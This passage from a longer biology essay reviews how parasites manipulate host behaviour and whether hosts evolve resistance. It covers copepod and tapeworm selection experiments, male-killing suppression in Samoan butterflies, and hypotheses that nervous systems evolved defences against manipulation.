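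This argument compares the total number of larvae that reach birds, but selection depends on which larvae get there. Even in the estuary, a larva in a stranded cockle could be more likely to reach a bird than one in a buried cockle if the birds still preferred stranded cockles. Manipulation could then persist even though it reduced the fluke population as a whole.

### Two parasites in one host

Wild hosts often carry several parasites, and a behaviour that helps one may kill another. Hafer and Milinski found that an infective tapeworm in a copepod suppressed a younger one's effect on the host's behaviour. Two tapeworms with the same interest strengthened each other's effect, but only once they were infective.

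In *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, Hafer and Milinski (2016) then tested whether a worm can also sabotage a worm of another species. They infected copepods with the tapeworm and a roundworm, *Camallanus lacustris*, which also has to pass from copepod to fish. An infective roundworm completely suppressed the effect of a younger worm of either species. An infective tapeworm only partly suppressed a young roundworm's effect, and the copepod's activity ended up between the levels seen with each worm alone. The roundworm also seems to be the stronger manipulator.

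The infective worm's success is surprising. Hafer (2016), in *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens*, points out that the younger worm dies if it loses, while the older one is only delayed. Selection on the younger worm should therefore be stronger. But the younger worm needs the host for food and shelter, which limits how much it can interfere with the host's body. The older worm also benefits from arriving first. In the 2026 meta-analysis, hosts with worms of both stages behaved much like hosts with only infective worms, but this comparison drew on just 11 papers.

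The results are less clear-cut when parasites that need different hosts infect the same animal. Gammarids that carry both *P. laevis* and *P. minutus* stay at an intermediate depth, but they respond to light much like gammarids that carry only *P. laevis*, which needs a fish host. These were natural infections, so the evidence is only correlational.

A parasite that passes from mother to offspring should benefit especially from keeping its host alive. *P. minutus* normally makes gammarids rise in the water, but not when they also carry such a parasite, the single-celled *Dictyocoela*. *Dictyocoela* seems to suppress the manipulation, but this evidence too comes from natural infections, and experiments did not support a similar case. Gammarids that carried more of a certain roundworm were less manipulated by a fluke, yet removing the roundworms did not restore the manipulation and adding them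 did not reduce it.

A host could benefit from these conflicts if the winning parasite needed it alive, as *Dictyocoela* does, and if suppression did little damage. A copepod with two worms is worse off, because the older worm removes the protection that the younger one provided. A rival may also be unable to reverse some changes, such as the risk-taking that Hafer and Milinski attributed to hunger in infected sticklebacks.

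### Several changes at once

Many infections alter more than one trait. The fluke *Microphallus papillorobustus* makes gammarids swim to the surface when disturbed, move towards light, and swim upwards at other times. Each change makes them easier prey for birds. Thomas and colleagues suggest that this combination might evolve because a gammarid that rose only when disturbed would waste energy travelling up and down, often in response to disturbances that have nothing to do with birds. Attraction to light would keep it near the surface, where its response to disturbance is useful.

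Extra changes could also reduce losses to dead-end predators, as the faster escape swimming may do. Predators and hiding places differ between localities, so a parasite that alters several traits is more likely to make at least one change that works locally. These ideas are plausible, but researchers have seldom measured what each trait contributes.

Some of the changes in infected hosts may not help the parasite spread. Gammarids infected with a thorny-headed worm have a conspicuous yellow-orange spot, the colour of the worm inside them. Researchers painted the same spot on uninfected gammarids and hid it under brown paint on infected ones. They found no evidence that the colour helps explain why infected gammarids are more vulnerable to trout.

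Whether a parasite changes its host through one mechanism or several affects how the host can evolve resistance. In one study, isopods (relatives of woodlice) infected with a thorny-headed worm hid less and had darker abdomens, but those that hid least were not the darkest. This suggests two separate mechanisms. A host that evolved resistance to one would still be exposed through the other, so resistance might have to evolve in steps, each with a small benefit. If a single change in the host's nervous system caused all the effects, one mutation might block them all. But that part of the nervous system is presumably useful in uninfected hosts, so altering it could harm them.

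Manipulation is no less harmful to the host when the wrong predator eats it. A gammarid dies whether a trout or a crayfish eats it, so losses to predators in which the parasite cannot complete its life cycle reduce the parasite's gain while adding to the selection on hosts to resist.

That selection can only act on inherited differences between hosts. Infected animals of the same species vary a great deal in how strongly they respond, but the number of parasites, the parasites' genes, temperature and food can all cause some of this variation. In the meta-analysis, about 82% of the variation in the effects of infective worms remained unexplained after allowing for the paper, the host, the parasite and the host-parasite pairing, and some of that surely comes from differences in how people measured the effects. Some host populations seem less susceptible than others. To find out how much of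 the variation comes from inherited differences between hosts, researchers have to give different host families the same parasites under the same conditions.

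## Can hosts evolve resistance to being manipulated?

If copepods that barely respond to a worm have offspring that also barely respond to it, natural selection has something to act on. The direct way to find out is to breed from them. Hafer-Hahmann (2019), in *Behavior out of control*, did this for three generations with the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*. (She is the Hafer of the earlier experiments on tapeworms that share a copepod.)

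### Breeding copepods for resistance

Hafer-Hahmann gave each of 463 male copepods one tapeworm larva, and 159 became infected. She used only males because worms are hard to see in adult females, which are larger and less transparent. Tapeworm eggs can be refrigerated, so she could infect every generation of copepods with larvae from the same three worm families. This meant only the copepods could evolve during the experiment.

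She measured each copepod's activity on days 6 to 8 after infection, when the worm cannot yet infect a fish, and again on days 13 to 15, when it can. Each time she gave the copepod the same simulated predator attack as in the earlier experiments and recorded what share of the next minute and a half it spent moving. The difference was its manipulation score:

score = activity on days 13–15 − activity on days 6–8

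A worm gets a high score if it first slows its host and later speeds it up. Hafer-Hahmann used the difference in activity between the two periods so that she would not simply be breeding lively or sluggish copepods.

She founded a control line from a randomly chosen quarter of the infected males. Of the remaining males, the highest-scoring third founded a "susceptible" line and the lowest-scoring third a "resistant" one. She mated the founders with females whose behaviour she had not tested, infected their sons and repeated the procedure. In all, she analysed the behaviour of 1,517 copepods, including uninfected ones for comparison.

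The lines diverged as intended, with the susceptible line scoring higher than the resistant one. Differences this large among the lines would occur in about 1 in 40 such experiments if selection had no effect (p = 0.025). The control line scored between the other two and did not differ clearly from either.

But the copepods had not clearly changed in how they responded to the worm. A copepod that is more susceptible to manipulation should be slower than others while its worm is young and faster once the worm is infective. Instead, the susceptible copepods were more active than the resistant ones overall, with no statistical evidence that this difference was limited to infected animals. Hafer-Hahmann concludes that selection had at least partly altered how active the copepods were even without infection. Such a change, called a baseline shift, offsets the parasite's effect on the host's behaviour.

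A shift in baseline activity can look like resistance. For example, suppose that uninfected copepods move 50% of the time in one line and 30% in another. A young worm slows both to 10%, and when the worm becomes infective, each copepod returns to its usual level. The first line scores 40 and the second only 20, although the worm has had the same kind of effect on both. In Hafer-Hahmann's similar explanation, young worms seem to have lowered activity effectively whatever the copepod's baseline, but infective worms were less able to raise it, so the baseline affected the second measurement and therefore the score.

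A calmer baseline could still protect a copepod, because an infective worm would raise its activity from a lower level. But the copepod is calmer all its life, whether or not it ever meets a worm, and a copepod that moves less probably finds less food. Hafer-Hahmann doubts that copepods would gain much from this in nature, where few seem to carry the worm.

Selection may have changed more than the copepods' baseline activity. By the third generation, uninfected copepods from the susceptible and resistant lines no longer differed detectably, but those with an infective worm still did (p < 0.001). Real differences in response to the worm would produce this pattern, and Hafer-Hahmann thinks that copepods might evolve actual resistance given enough time. However, each line had only about 33 uninfected copepods in that generation, against 70 to 80 infected ones, so a remaining difference in baseline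 would have been harder to detect. Also, the susceptible line differed from the controls by then, but the resistant line did not (p = 0.91), although it had been less active than the controls at this stage in the first two generations. The experiment therefore ended with better evidence for increased susceptibility to the worm than for resistance to it.

The worms infected all the lines equally often and grew and developed equally well in them, so the copepods had not evolved resistance to infection either. In the last generation, Hafer-Hahmann also gave about a third of the copepods larvae from a worm family their line had not met before, and this did not change the results.

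### What three generations can show

Animal breeders predict the result of selection with a simple equation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the selected parents differ from the average of their population, R is how far their offspring differ from it, and h² is the heritability, which is roughly the share of the variation that offspring inherit. Hafer-Hahmann reports S for each round of selection. Added up over the three rounds, the selected males were 0.72 below average in the resistant line and 0.70 above it in the susceptible line. She selected only fathers, which halves the effect, so the expected gap between the two lines at the end is

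h² × (0.72 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.71 × h²

With a heritability of 0.3, the two lines' scores should have ended up about 0.21 apart, or 21 percentage points of time spent moving. With a heritability of 0.1, the gap should have been about 0.07. Individual copepods varied so much that chance alone would typically separate two lines of this size by about 0.03. So the experiment could easily have detected strongly heritable resistance, but it could have missed weakly heritable resistance.

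A copepod's score also depends on its worm, which probably reduced the heritability. Some males that founded the resistant line may have scored low only because they received a worm that manipulated weakly, and these males would have passed no resistance on to their sons.

Three generations also gave new mutations almost no time to arise, so selection could only act on variants already in the laboratory culture. That culture came from one lagoon in northern Germany, and each line had at most 30 fathers per generation. If one copepod in a million carries a mutation that blocks the worm's effect, an experiment this small would almost certainly miss it, but a wild population of many millions might contain it.

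A companion to the copepod experiment let only the worm evolve. In *Experimental evolution of parasitic host manipulation*, Hafer-Hahmann (2019) took the tapeworm through its whole life cycle in the laboratory and selected it for or against manipulation, again for three generations. This time manipulation responded to selection. The difference in activity between copepods carrying the two kinds of worm grew with each generation, according to Schnydrig (2019) in *Evolutionary nightmare*, a news article from the institute where Hafer-Hahmann worked. The worm therefore inherits some of its ability to manipulate, as Dawkins's idea of an extended phenotype requires.

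The changes in manipulation had no obvious drawbacks for the worm. This counts against Poulin's argument about the drawbacks of manipulation, at least for this parasite at this stage, although some that appear when food is short might not show up in a laboratory.

Together, the two experiments suggest that this tapeworm population had more variation for selection to act on in its ability to manipulate than the copepods had in their ability to resist. They don't show that the worms evolve faster than copepods in nature, because the worms have longer generations. A worm spends months in a fish, while copepods breed within weeks.

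### Resistance that already exists

Wild populations have had far longer than three generations to evolve, so differences between them may show what selection can achieve. Franceschi, Cornet and colleagues (2010), in *Variation between populations and local adaptation in acanthocephalan-induced parasite manipulation*, ran experimental infections between six populations of the thorny-headed worm *Pomphorhynchus laevis* and its gammarid host. The worm did not occur naturally in one host population, and that population was more sensitive to manipulation than all those that lived with the worm.

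The result is what we would expect if hosts evolve resistance to manipulation, and Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the resistance may be general. Worms were no better at manipulating gammarids from their own locality than gammarids from elsewhere, so neither the worms nor the gammarids seem to have adapted to their local counterparts. But only one population was naive, and it could have differed from the others for reasons unrelated to the worm, such as predators or water quality.

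Living together can also make a host easier to manipulate, because the parasite adapts too. *Differences between populations in host manipulation by the tapeworm Schistocephalus solidus* (Hafer, 2018) cites a finding that thorny-headed worms change levels of the neurotransmitter serotonin in the brain of the gammarid species they evolved with but not in a species that is new to them. If a worm's chemistry has to fit its host's nervous system, it may fail in an unfamiliar host even if that host has evolved no resistance.

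Hafer's own experiment compared populations of copepods and tapeworms. How strongly a young worm slowed its host depended on the copepod's population but not the worm's, and the reverse was true of an infective worm's effect. These results are hard to reconcile with the selection experiment, in which the lasting differences between lines appeared when the worms were infective. Hafer-Hahmann suggests that copepod populations may differ from each other in resistance to being slowed but vary little within themselves, so selection on a single population would have little variation to act on. She adds that a copepod that could resist only one of the two effects would do better to resist the infective worm's, because the copepod dies if that worm succeeds.

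The best evidence that individuals in one species inherit different degrees of resistance comes from the wasp *Leptopilina boulardi*, which lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae. Only one wasp can emerge from each larva, so a healthy female usually rejects a larva that already contains an egg. Females infected with a virus called LbFV readily lay in such larvae, and their offspring then have to compete to survive. The virus benefits because it can spread to uninfected families when young wasps share a larva. *Competitive outcome of multiple infections in a behavior‐manipulating virus/wasp interaction* describes a model of this conflict, in which the best rate of laying in occupied larvae is always higher for the virus than for the wasp.

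Hafer-Hahmann cites an experiment by Martinez, Fleury and Varaldi (2012) on whether wasps can resist this manipulation. They took 30 family lines of the wasp from five populations, infected them all with the same strain of the virus and counted the eggs in the fly larvae. Some lines laid fewer extra eggs than others, and the difference persisted across generations. The resistant lines carried no less virus, so they had inherited resistance to manipulation rather than to infection. Few studies of manipulated hosts can distinguish the two.

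Yet wasps from places where the virus was common were no more resistant than wasps from places where it was rare. Resistance varies, but this experiment gives no sign that the virus has selected for it. Resistance might have a drawback that keeps it from spreading. The most and least resistant lines produced different numbers of eggs, but two lines can differ in fertility for many reasons.

### The butterfly that got its males back

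The clearest case of a host defeating a manipulator involves reproduction rather than behaviour. *Wolbachia* are bacteria that live inside the cells of many insects and pass from mother to offspring through her eggs, so sons cannot pass them on. In the blue moon butterfly, *Hypolimnas bolina*, one strain kills infected sons as embryos. This does not reduce the strain's transmission, and it may leave more food for the sisters, which do pass it on.

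In Samoa about 99% of the females were infected, and there were roughly 100 females for every male. Written records and museum specimens indicate that this had lasted for over a century. But on the island of Upolu the sex ratio went from 100 to 1 in 2001 to equal by 2006. Scientific American's *But Madame Butterfly, Where Are All the Males?* reports that on neighbouring Savaii males rose from 1% to 39% of the population between 2005 and 2006, in about ten generations.

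Biologists already knew that the same strain of *Wolbachia* lived harmlessly in males in Southeast Asia. Either the bacterium there had lost its ability to kill, or the butterflies had learned, in the evolutionary sense, to survive it. To find out, Hornett, Charlat and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of Male-Killer Suppression in a Natural Population*, mated infected females from Moorea, in French Polynesia, with males from Thailand and the Philippines. The sons survived. Hornett and colleagues then mated daughters from these crosses either with Moorean males or with more Southeast Asian ones. In the family line they crossed with Philippine butterflies, the numbers were:

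| Generation | Fathers from Moorea (sons : daughters) | Fathers from the Philippines (sons : daughters) |
|---|---|---|
| First cross | – | 29 : 43 |
| Second | 6 : 38 | 26 : 36 |
| Third | 8 : 69 | 31 : 36 |

As Moorean genes replaced the Philippine ones, sons began to die again. So the bacterium could still kill males, and something in the Southeast Asian butterflies' genes had been stopping it. When Hornett and colleagues moved the Southeast Asian bacterium into Moorean butterflies, it too killed males within two or three generations.

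The crosses also show that the suppressor, the gene that blocks the killing, must act in the embryo itself, because the first sons inherited it from their fathers and their mothers lacked it. One copy was enough to save them, so the gene is dominant. In the third generation of the reverse cross, 5 of 13 families showed complete male-killing. A single dominant gene should produce this in half the families, while a pair of genes that were both necessary would produce it in three quarters. The data fit a single gene and rule out the pair.

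### Why the wait was long and the spread was fast

Every butterfly has one mother and one father, so the males of a population together have as many offspring as the females. If there are 100 females per male, the average male has 100 times as many offspring as the average female. A gene that lets sons survive therefore has an enormous advantage in such a population.

Hornett, Moran and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Sex Ratio Distorter Suppression Affects a 25 cM Genomic Region*, modelled what would happen in Samoa if a single male arrived with two copies of the suppressor. Nearly all the males that survive in the next generation are his sons, each with one copy, so half of the males' copies of the gene are suppressors. Males supply half the genes of the following generation, so the suppressor then makes up about a quarter of all copies. It passes 95% within 10 to 15 generations.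 Its advantage shrinks as it spreads, because males become less scarce.

The advantage also depends on how common the infection is. In the 2006 simulations, the suppressor took 48 generations to rise from a frequency of 1% to 95% when 90% of females were infected, and 55 generations when 80% were. It took fewer than 100 generations at any infection rate above half.

But selection can favour a gene only once it is present. The genetic evidence suggests that Samoa's butterflies went a century without resistance because the suppressor had not yet arrived. When a gene spreads quickly, neighbouring DNA on the chromosome spreads with it. Hornett and colleagues compared butterflies caught in 2001 and 2006 at 12 places along the chromosome that carries the suppressor, and at nine places on other chromosomes. The frequencies of genetic variants had changed at 11 of the 12 places and at none of the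 nine. The change was largest close to the suppressor, where genetic diversity had roughly halved. A population crash or a wave of ordinary immigration would have changed the other chromosomes too.

At four of those 11 places, the variant that had become common was missing from the 2001 sample. This suggests that an immigrant brought the suppressor, although a new mutation in the same part of the chromosome is also possible. An immigrant must have come a long way, because the suppressor was absent from Fiji and American Samoa, the nearest island groups. Among the places with museum specimens, only the Philippines had surviving infected males in the late nineteenth century, and butterflies in Borneo were still losing their sons in the 1960s. The suppressor seems to have spread quickly within each population and slowly between them.

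The butterfly has evolved resistance to the killing of its males but not to infection. *Wolbachia* still infects practically every butterfly in Samoa because the males it no longer kills now help it in another way. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, her embryos die.

The suppressor may also do some harm to butterflies that carry two copies. This could explain why the variant most closely associated with it levelled off at about 67%, when the model predicted more than 87%. Several other variants that had spread with it had declined or vanished by 2010, probably because they were harmful. *Wolbachia* might also evolve a way around the suppressor, and Sylvain Charlat, one of the biologists who documented the change, told Scientific American that he expected it to. The variants nearest the suppressor were as common in 2010 as in 2006, so the butterflies had not lost it by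 then.

### Why is there so little evidence?

Nobody has documented a comparable success for hosts against behavioural manipulation. One reason may be that few researchers have looked, because the necessary experiments take far more work than comparing infected animals with uninfected ones. Researchers also rarely know how the parasite acts on its host, so they cannot search the host's genes for a change that would block it. *Hooking the scientific community on thorny-headed worms*, a review of one of the best-studied groups of manipulators, describes knowledge of their manipulation as fragmentary, mainly because researchers have studied too few species and mechanisms.

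Weak selection is another possible reason. The contrast between the butterfly and the copepod supports it, since almost every Samoan butterfly was infected, while the tapeworm is very rare in wild copepods. But weak selection cannot explain the laboratory result, because Hafer-Hahmann bred only from infected males and selected them strongly, and the copepods still didn't evolve clear resistance. The Samoan butterflies also went a century without evolving resistance, despite some of the strongest selection ever recorded in nature. Both hosts seem to have lacked the right genetic variation, and in the butterfly this evidently delayed resistance.

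It may also be hard for a single gene to block a change in behaviour. The suppressor only has to protect one process in the embryo, but a host whose parasite works through several mechanisms might have to evolve resistance to each one separately.

Hosts may often suppress a parasite's manipulation so well that nobody notices it. Hornett and colleagues point out that a suppressed male-killer looks like a harmless infection. They found out that the Southeast Asian bacterium could kill males only because they bred it into butterflies without the suppressor. Likewise, a strain of *Wolbachia* that does not kill males in one species of moth did so when researchers moved it into a closely related species. Hosts usually have suppressors for other genetic elements that distort the sex ratio, such as certain "selfish" chromosomes. Geneticists often discover these elements only when they cross two populations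 and the suppression breaks down.

Hosts may also have evolved resistance to behavioural manipulators without anyone noticing. Biologists choose which parasites to study largely because the host does something strange, so a host that had evolved to ignore its parasite would be unlikely to attract their attention. The well-known cases would then be those in which the host has not evolved resistance, at least not yet.

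This idea is easy to overuse, because it could explain any parasite that has no visible effect. But it can be tested. If hosts have evolved to block a parasite's manipulation, the parasite should still change the behaviour of related hosts that have never lived with it. The gammarids from the worm-free population fit a weaker form of this prediction, since the worm manipulated them more than it did experienced ones. The serotonin result is evidence against it. A stronger test would be to put worms that have no apparent effect on their usual host into naive hosts of the same species.

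## Could nervous systems be built to resist manipulation?

If hosts can evolve resistance that nobody notices, some of it may lie in the ordinary workings of their nervous systems. The biologists Andrew Read and Victoria Braithwaite raised this possibility in 2012, in an afterword to a book chapter. They noted that immunologists study how hosts kill parasites, but researchers knew next to nothing about how hosts counter manipulation. "How much of our neural complexity is a necessary defense against manipulative invaders?" they asked. They also wondered whether brains have so much spare capacity because parasites sometimes disable part of it.

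The psychologist Marco Del Giudice seems to have been the first to follow this up, and he worked it out in detail in *Invisible Designers* (2019). Parasites have been changing animals' behaviour for hundreds of millions of years, and the ability has evolved independently at least 20 times. Del Giudice argues that selection for countermeasures must therefore have affected how nervous systems work, even in animals that no parasite manipulates today.

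He sorts the possible countermeasures into four kinds. A host can restrict access to its brain, force the parasite to use more resources to manipulate it, make its internal signals more complex, or make its brain better able to keep working when disturbed. He searched the neuroscience literature for mechanisms that might serve each purpose. He calls this search exploratory and does not claim to have shown that any of the mechanisms evolved as a defence against manipulation.

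### Keeping parasites out of the brain

In vertebrates and some invertebrates, including insects and crustaceans, a barrier of cells separates the brain from the blood. This blood–brain barrier physically blocks many parasites. At least in mammals, it also has transport proteins that carry dopamine and several other neurotransmitters out of the brain but not into it. If a worm elsewhere in the body released dopamine into the blood, that dopamine should therefore have little direct effect on the brain.

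The blood-brain barrier has to let some things through, and parasites can use the same openings. *Trypanosoma brucei*, the single-celled parasite that causes sleeping sickness, stimulates the release of immune signals that help white blood cells cross into the brain. The parasite may cross the same way, but its route is uncertain. Other parasites enter along the nerve that carries smell signals. A parasite can also affect the brain through a gland. *Toxoplasma* invades a male rat's testes and stimulates them to make testosterone, which then alters the brain.

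A host can also change the molecules that parasites attach to. Many parasites bind to particular sugars on the surface of cells. People have lost the ability to make one of these sugars, Neu5Gc, and vertebrates that have plenty of it in other tissues have very little in the brain. There is recent evidence that this scarcity protects the brain from bacterial toxins that bind to Neu5Gc.

Some hosts make decoys. Several bacteria and fungi enter human cells by binding to a protein called CEACAM1. Certain white blood cells carry a similar protein, CEACAM3, and swallow any microbe that binds to it. Microbes therefore benefit from binding to CEACAM1 but not CEACAM3, and the gene for CEACAM3 is one of the fastest-evolving in the human genome, as expected if it has to keep up with them. It is unknown whether brain cells carry decoys against manipulators, and Del Giudice's only candidate is NCAM-120,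 which may act as a decoy for the rabies virus.

### Making manipulation expensive

The most direct way for a parasite to control behaviour would be to release a neurotransmitter. Nerve cells detect neurotransmitters with proteins called receptors. If a host evolves fewer or less sensitive receptors, or breaks the neurotransmitter down faster, a parasite has to make more of it for the same effect. The host has to make more too, but can do so more easily because it is usually much larger.

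Suppose a host has 10,000 units of energy a day and uses one to make a certain neurotransmitter. A parasite inside it has 20 units and must match the host's output to change the host's behaviour, which takes 5% of the parasite's energy. If the host evolves to need ten times as much neurotransmitter, the share of energy used to make it rises from 0.01% to 0.1% for the host and from 5% to 50% for the parasite.

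The parasite might do better to act indirectly, for example by slowing the breakdown of the neurotransmitter that the host makes. Suppose that this takes only 5% of its energy but raises its chance of transmission half as much. In the earlier model, with p = 0.1 and b = 0.6, a parasite that manipulates at full strength then gets these results:

| Parasite's method | Chance of reaching the next host | Parasite's fitness |
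|---|---|---|
| Makes the neurotransmitter, before the host's change | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Makes the neurotransmitter, after the host's change | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Acts indirectly, before or after | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Selection strongly favours the direct method before the host's change and slightly favours the indirect one afterwards. The host's chance of ending up inside the parasite's next host falls from 0.70 to 0.40, but the defence does not stop the manipulation. Even a parasite with no indirect method would have a fitness of 0.35, compared with 0.10 if it didn't manipulate.

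Most known manipulators act indirectly. *Toxoplasma* cysts in the brain release an enzyme that makes infected nerve cells produce more dopamine. Some wasp larvae that live in caterpillars slow the breakdown of octopamine, a neurotransmitter that suppresses the caterpillars' feeding. The wasp that uses a ladybird as a bodyguard injects a virus along with its egg. The virus infects the ladybird's nervous system and seems to paralyse it through the ladybird's own immune response.

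The jewel wasp is an exception. It stings a cockroach in the brain with venom that contains dopamine or something like it. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour and then becomes sluggish, and the wasp leads it to a nest and lays an egg on it. Del Giudice points out that the wasp is nearly as big as the cockroach, so it has the resources to make the neurotransmitter, and that its sting bypasses the blood–brain barrier.

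This pattern fits his hypothesis, but parasites should use methods that take little energy whatever the reason the direct ones take more. Signals between nerve cells may take a lot of energy to imitate for reasons unrelated to parasites. He also argues that once most parasites acted indirectly, the host would be wasting energy on signals it no longer needed for defence, and selection might reverse easily changed traits such as the number of receptors. The hypothesis is therefore difficult to test, because it is consistent with finding either high-energy or low-energy signals in living animals.

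A host could also use signals that harm whatever makes them. Dopamine tends to break down into compounds that damage proteins and DNA. Some green algae use it to repel grazing animals, and few microbes can make it. Several neuropeptides, the small proteins that nerve cells use as signals, kill bacteria, yeast and protozoa. The standard view is that these peptides carry signals and also protect the brain from infection. Del Giudice suggests that nervous systems may have adopted them as signals because they kill microbes. Parasites could evolve ways to neutralise toxic signals, which also endanger the host. Dopamine can damage the cells that make it, which might be why so few parts of the brain produce it.

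### Making signals hard to copy

Some behaviours depend on several signals at once. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* needs both serotonin and a neuropeptide to lay eggs normally, so a parasite controlling its egg-laying would have to supply both, possibly in the right amounts and order.

The timing of a signal can matter as well. The brain hormone GnRH starts the chain of signals that controls the sex hormones. It works in pulses, and a constant level shuts the chain down, so a parasite that released it steadily would suppress the sex hormones instead of stimulating them.

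Del Giudice's most speculative suggestion is that each host might use a slightly different version of the same signals. A parasite that needs a predator to eat its host gets only one trial per host, so it can't adapt to that individual as a fast-breeding microbe might. But such variation would look just like ordinary developmental errors.

Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012) argue in *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution* that complexity slows a parasite down. In their model, mutations let a parasite raise or lower the host's internal signals, but the parasite has no information about what the signals do. If the host responds to its signals by a simple rule, each correct change helps the parasite a little, so helpful mutations spread one after another. Under a more complex rule, changing either of two signals alone harms the parasite and only the right combination helps, so the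 parasite population has to pass through a harmful intermediate stage.

For a population of N parasites, a mutation rate μ and a disadvantage δ at the intermediate stage, the expected numbers of generations are roughly:

simple rule: 1 / (μ√N)

complex rule: e^((N − 1)δ) / μ

With illustrative values of 500 parasites, a mutation rate of one in a million and a disadvantage of 1%, the simple rule lasts about 45,000 generations and the complex one about 150 million. Chastain and colleagues also proved that a host can have a rule under which the parasite must alter all n signals. The waiting time then grows exponentially with n, while the rule's complexity grows only in proportion to n.

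The advantage can reverse if the parasite population is enormous, because both mutations then arise together in some individual almost immediately. With the same values and a 10% advantage for the successful combination, the reversal happens above about 64 billion parasites. Bacteria could reach such numbers more easily than worms.

Chastain and colleagues built the model for immune signalling, and Del Giudice says the same logic applies to nerves and hormones. But in the model each mutation alters one signal. An infection that sets off the host's general immune response can change many brain signals in a single step, so a parasite that does this may avoid most of the difficulty.

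A comparison between gammarids and rodents supports the idea that a more complex chemical code is harder to manipulate. Gammarids injected with serotonin behave just like gammarids infected with worms, so a single chemical can produce the whole set of changes. Raising dopamine in rodents does not make them lose their fear of cats and seems, if anything, to make them more cautious. Rodents may have a more complex code, but *Toxoplasma* may also depend on something other than dopamine, in which case this result is not evidence of a defence.

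More complex signalling uses more energy, but Del Giudice thinks the new weaknesses it creates are a greater disadvantage. Each extra receptor or neuropeptide can mutate, interfere with other signals or give a parasite another target.

### Staying normal under attack

Robustness helps when a parasite has already reached the brain and altered its signals. One form is redundancy, where several parts do the same job. *C. elegans* has three kinds of nerve cell that help it avoid heat, and it still avoids heat after losing one kind. Separate circuits for feeding, mating and escape would also limit the damage, because a parasite would have to attack each one, but they would be harder to coordinate.

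Many biological systems compromise by passing several partly separate pathways through a small shared core. This makes the system easier for the organism to control, but a parasite that affects the core affects everything connected to it. *Toxoplasma* and other parasites tend to act on widely used substances such as dopamine and serotonin. *Neural strategies in parasitic manipulation* (2025) reviews the evidence and finds that unrelated parasitic animals have evolved to target similar neural pathways. This fits Del Giudice's account, but it could also be because the same few neurotransmitters occur throughout the animal kingdom, so any parasite that evolves to affect nerves is likely to affect them.

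Feedback is another form of robustness. When a signal rises above its normal level, the body reduces it. Suppose that a parasite adds an amount d to a signal, and that each hour the host subtracts G times the excess it measured an hour earlier. The excess then settles at

d / (1 + G)

With G at 0.5, the host removes a third of the parasite's effect, and with G at 0.9 it removes nearly half. If G is above 1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the signal swings more and more widely. A host can correct more strongly only if it also measures faster. Strong feedback also makes the host's behaviour less flexible, because it resists changes the host itself needs to make. A parasite could also exploit the system by interfering with the receptors that measure the signal.

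A host could tighten its feedback only when it detects an attack. Its immune system already affects its brain during infection, changing serotonin and dopamine and causing sickness behaviour. Del Giudice suggests that part of this response may make manipulation harder. An animal too lethargic to move, for example, can't carry a parasite to a new habitat. If a parasite that raises serotonin infects nearly every host, the species might instead evolve permanently lower serotonin, although an uninfected animal would then have too little.

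### Why small, cold-blooded animals can afford least

Most of these defences take extra energy or nerve cells, and a small animal has little energy and few cells to spare. Its nerve cells are also small, which makes them noisier, and their thin fibres carry signals more slowly and less accurately. Correcting the errors would take still more cells. Cold makes the problem worse, because nerve fibres generate more random signals at low temperatures and so can't be as thin as in a warm-blooded animal. Insects save cells with shortcuts, such as a few "command" neurons that each control a complex behaviour. A parasite that affected one of these neurons could trigger the whole behaviour.

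Whether a parasite has the resources to copy a host's signal depends on its size relative to the host, while a host's capacity for redundancy and complex codes depends on the size of its own brain. A microbe is tiny even beside an ant, so an ant should be well defended against a bacterium that releases neurotransmitters. But the ant's small brain would not protect it from a bacterium that acts indirectly.

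Ants might be easy to manipulate because they live in colonies, as well as because they are small. A worker usually does not reproduce, and its death does little harm to the colony, so the colony gains little from a defence that uses up resources and saves only the worker. Comparing social insects with solitary relatives of similar size would show how much this matters.

### Are large, warm-blooded animals better protected?

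Del Giudice proposes that large brains may be so much more complex than their parasites that complex manipulation is impossible. Parasites could still make such hosts ill or damage their brains, but they could not produce coordinated behaviour like that of a caterpillar guarding cocoons. He calls the argument speculative and notes that nobody has documented complex manipulation in larger warm-blooded animals.

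Rabies is the most obvious objection to the idea that human brains are too well defended to manipulate. In dogs, the virus causes saliva to build up, makes the animal avoid water and sets off bouts of aggressive biting, which together help it spread. It causes similar symptoms in people. Del Giudice accepts that this counts against the idea, but adds that people almost never pass rabies to each other, so the human symptoms are probably a by-product. Even if the virus did not evolve to produce these coordinated symptoms in people, the brain's defences did not stop it from doing so.

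*Toxoplasma* is a harder case to interpret. *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore* (Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues, 2022) links infection with greater risk-taking in 26 years of data on Yellowstone wolves. Wolves whose territories overlapped areas with many cougars were more likely to be infected. *Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids* reports a similar link in wild hyenas, and *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive* (2025) found that deer that approach people are more likely to carry antibodies to the parasite. All three links are correlations, and bold animals may simply meet the parasite more often. *Exploring similarities and differences between Toxoplasma gondii and Neospora caninum infections* reports almost no evidence of changed behaviour in domestic dogs.

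If infection does make wolves and hyenas bolder, large brains do not prevent manipulation altogether. But general boldness is much simpler than guarding a cocoon, so Del Giudice could accept these results. His claim then depends on what counts as complex, and he gives no measure of complexity.

Lafferty and Shaw (2013), in *Comparing mechanisms of host manipulation across host and parasite taxa*, give some support to the idea that parasites affect large-brained hosts more crudely. They classified manipulation by 55 genera of parasites that need a predator to eat their host. Parasites of vertebrates more often weakened the host's reaction to predators, while parasites of invertebrates more often brought the host into contact with predators. A tapeworm that lodges in a moose's lungs, for instance, probably makes the moose easier for wolves to catch, and it can do so without affecting the moose's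 brain.

But their comparison covers all vertebrates, and some small ones behave strangely when infected. A fluke that settles on the brain of the California killifish makes the fish jerk and swim to the surface, and birds eat infected fish about 30 times as often as uninfected ones. Poulin (1994) found that parasites changed where vertebrates live more than where invertebrates live. Lafferty and Shaw attribute that result to roundworms that do not rely on predators.

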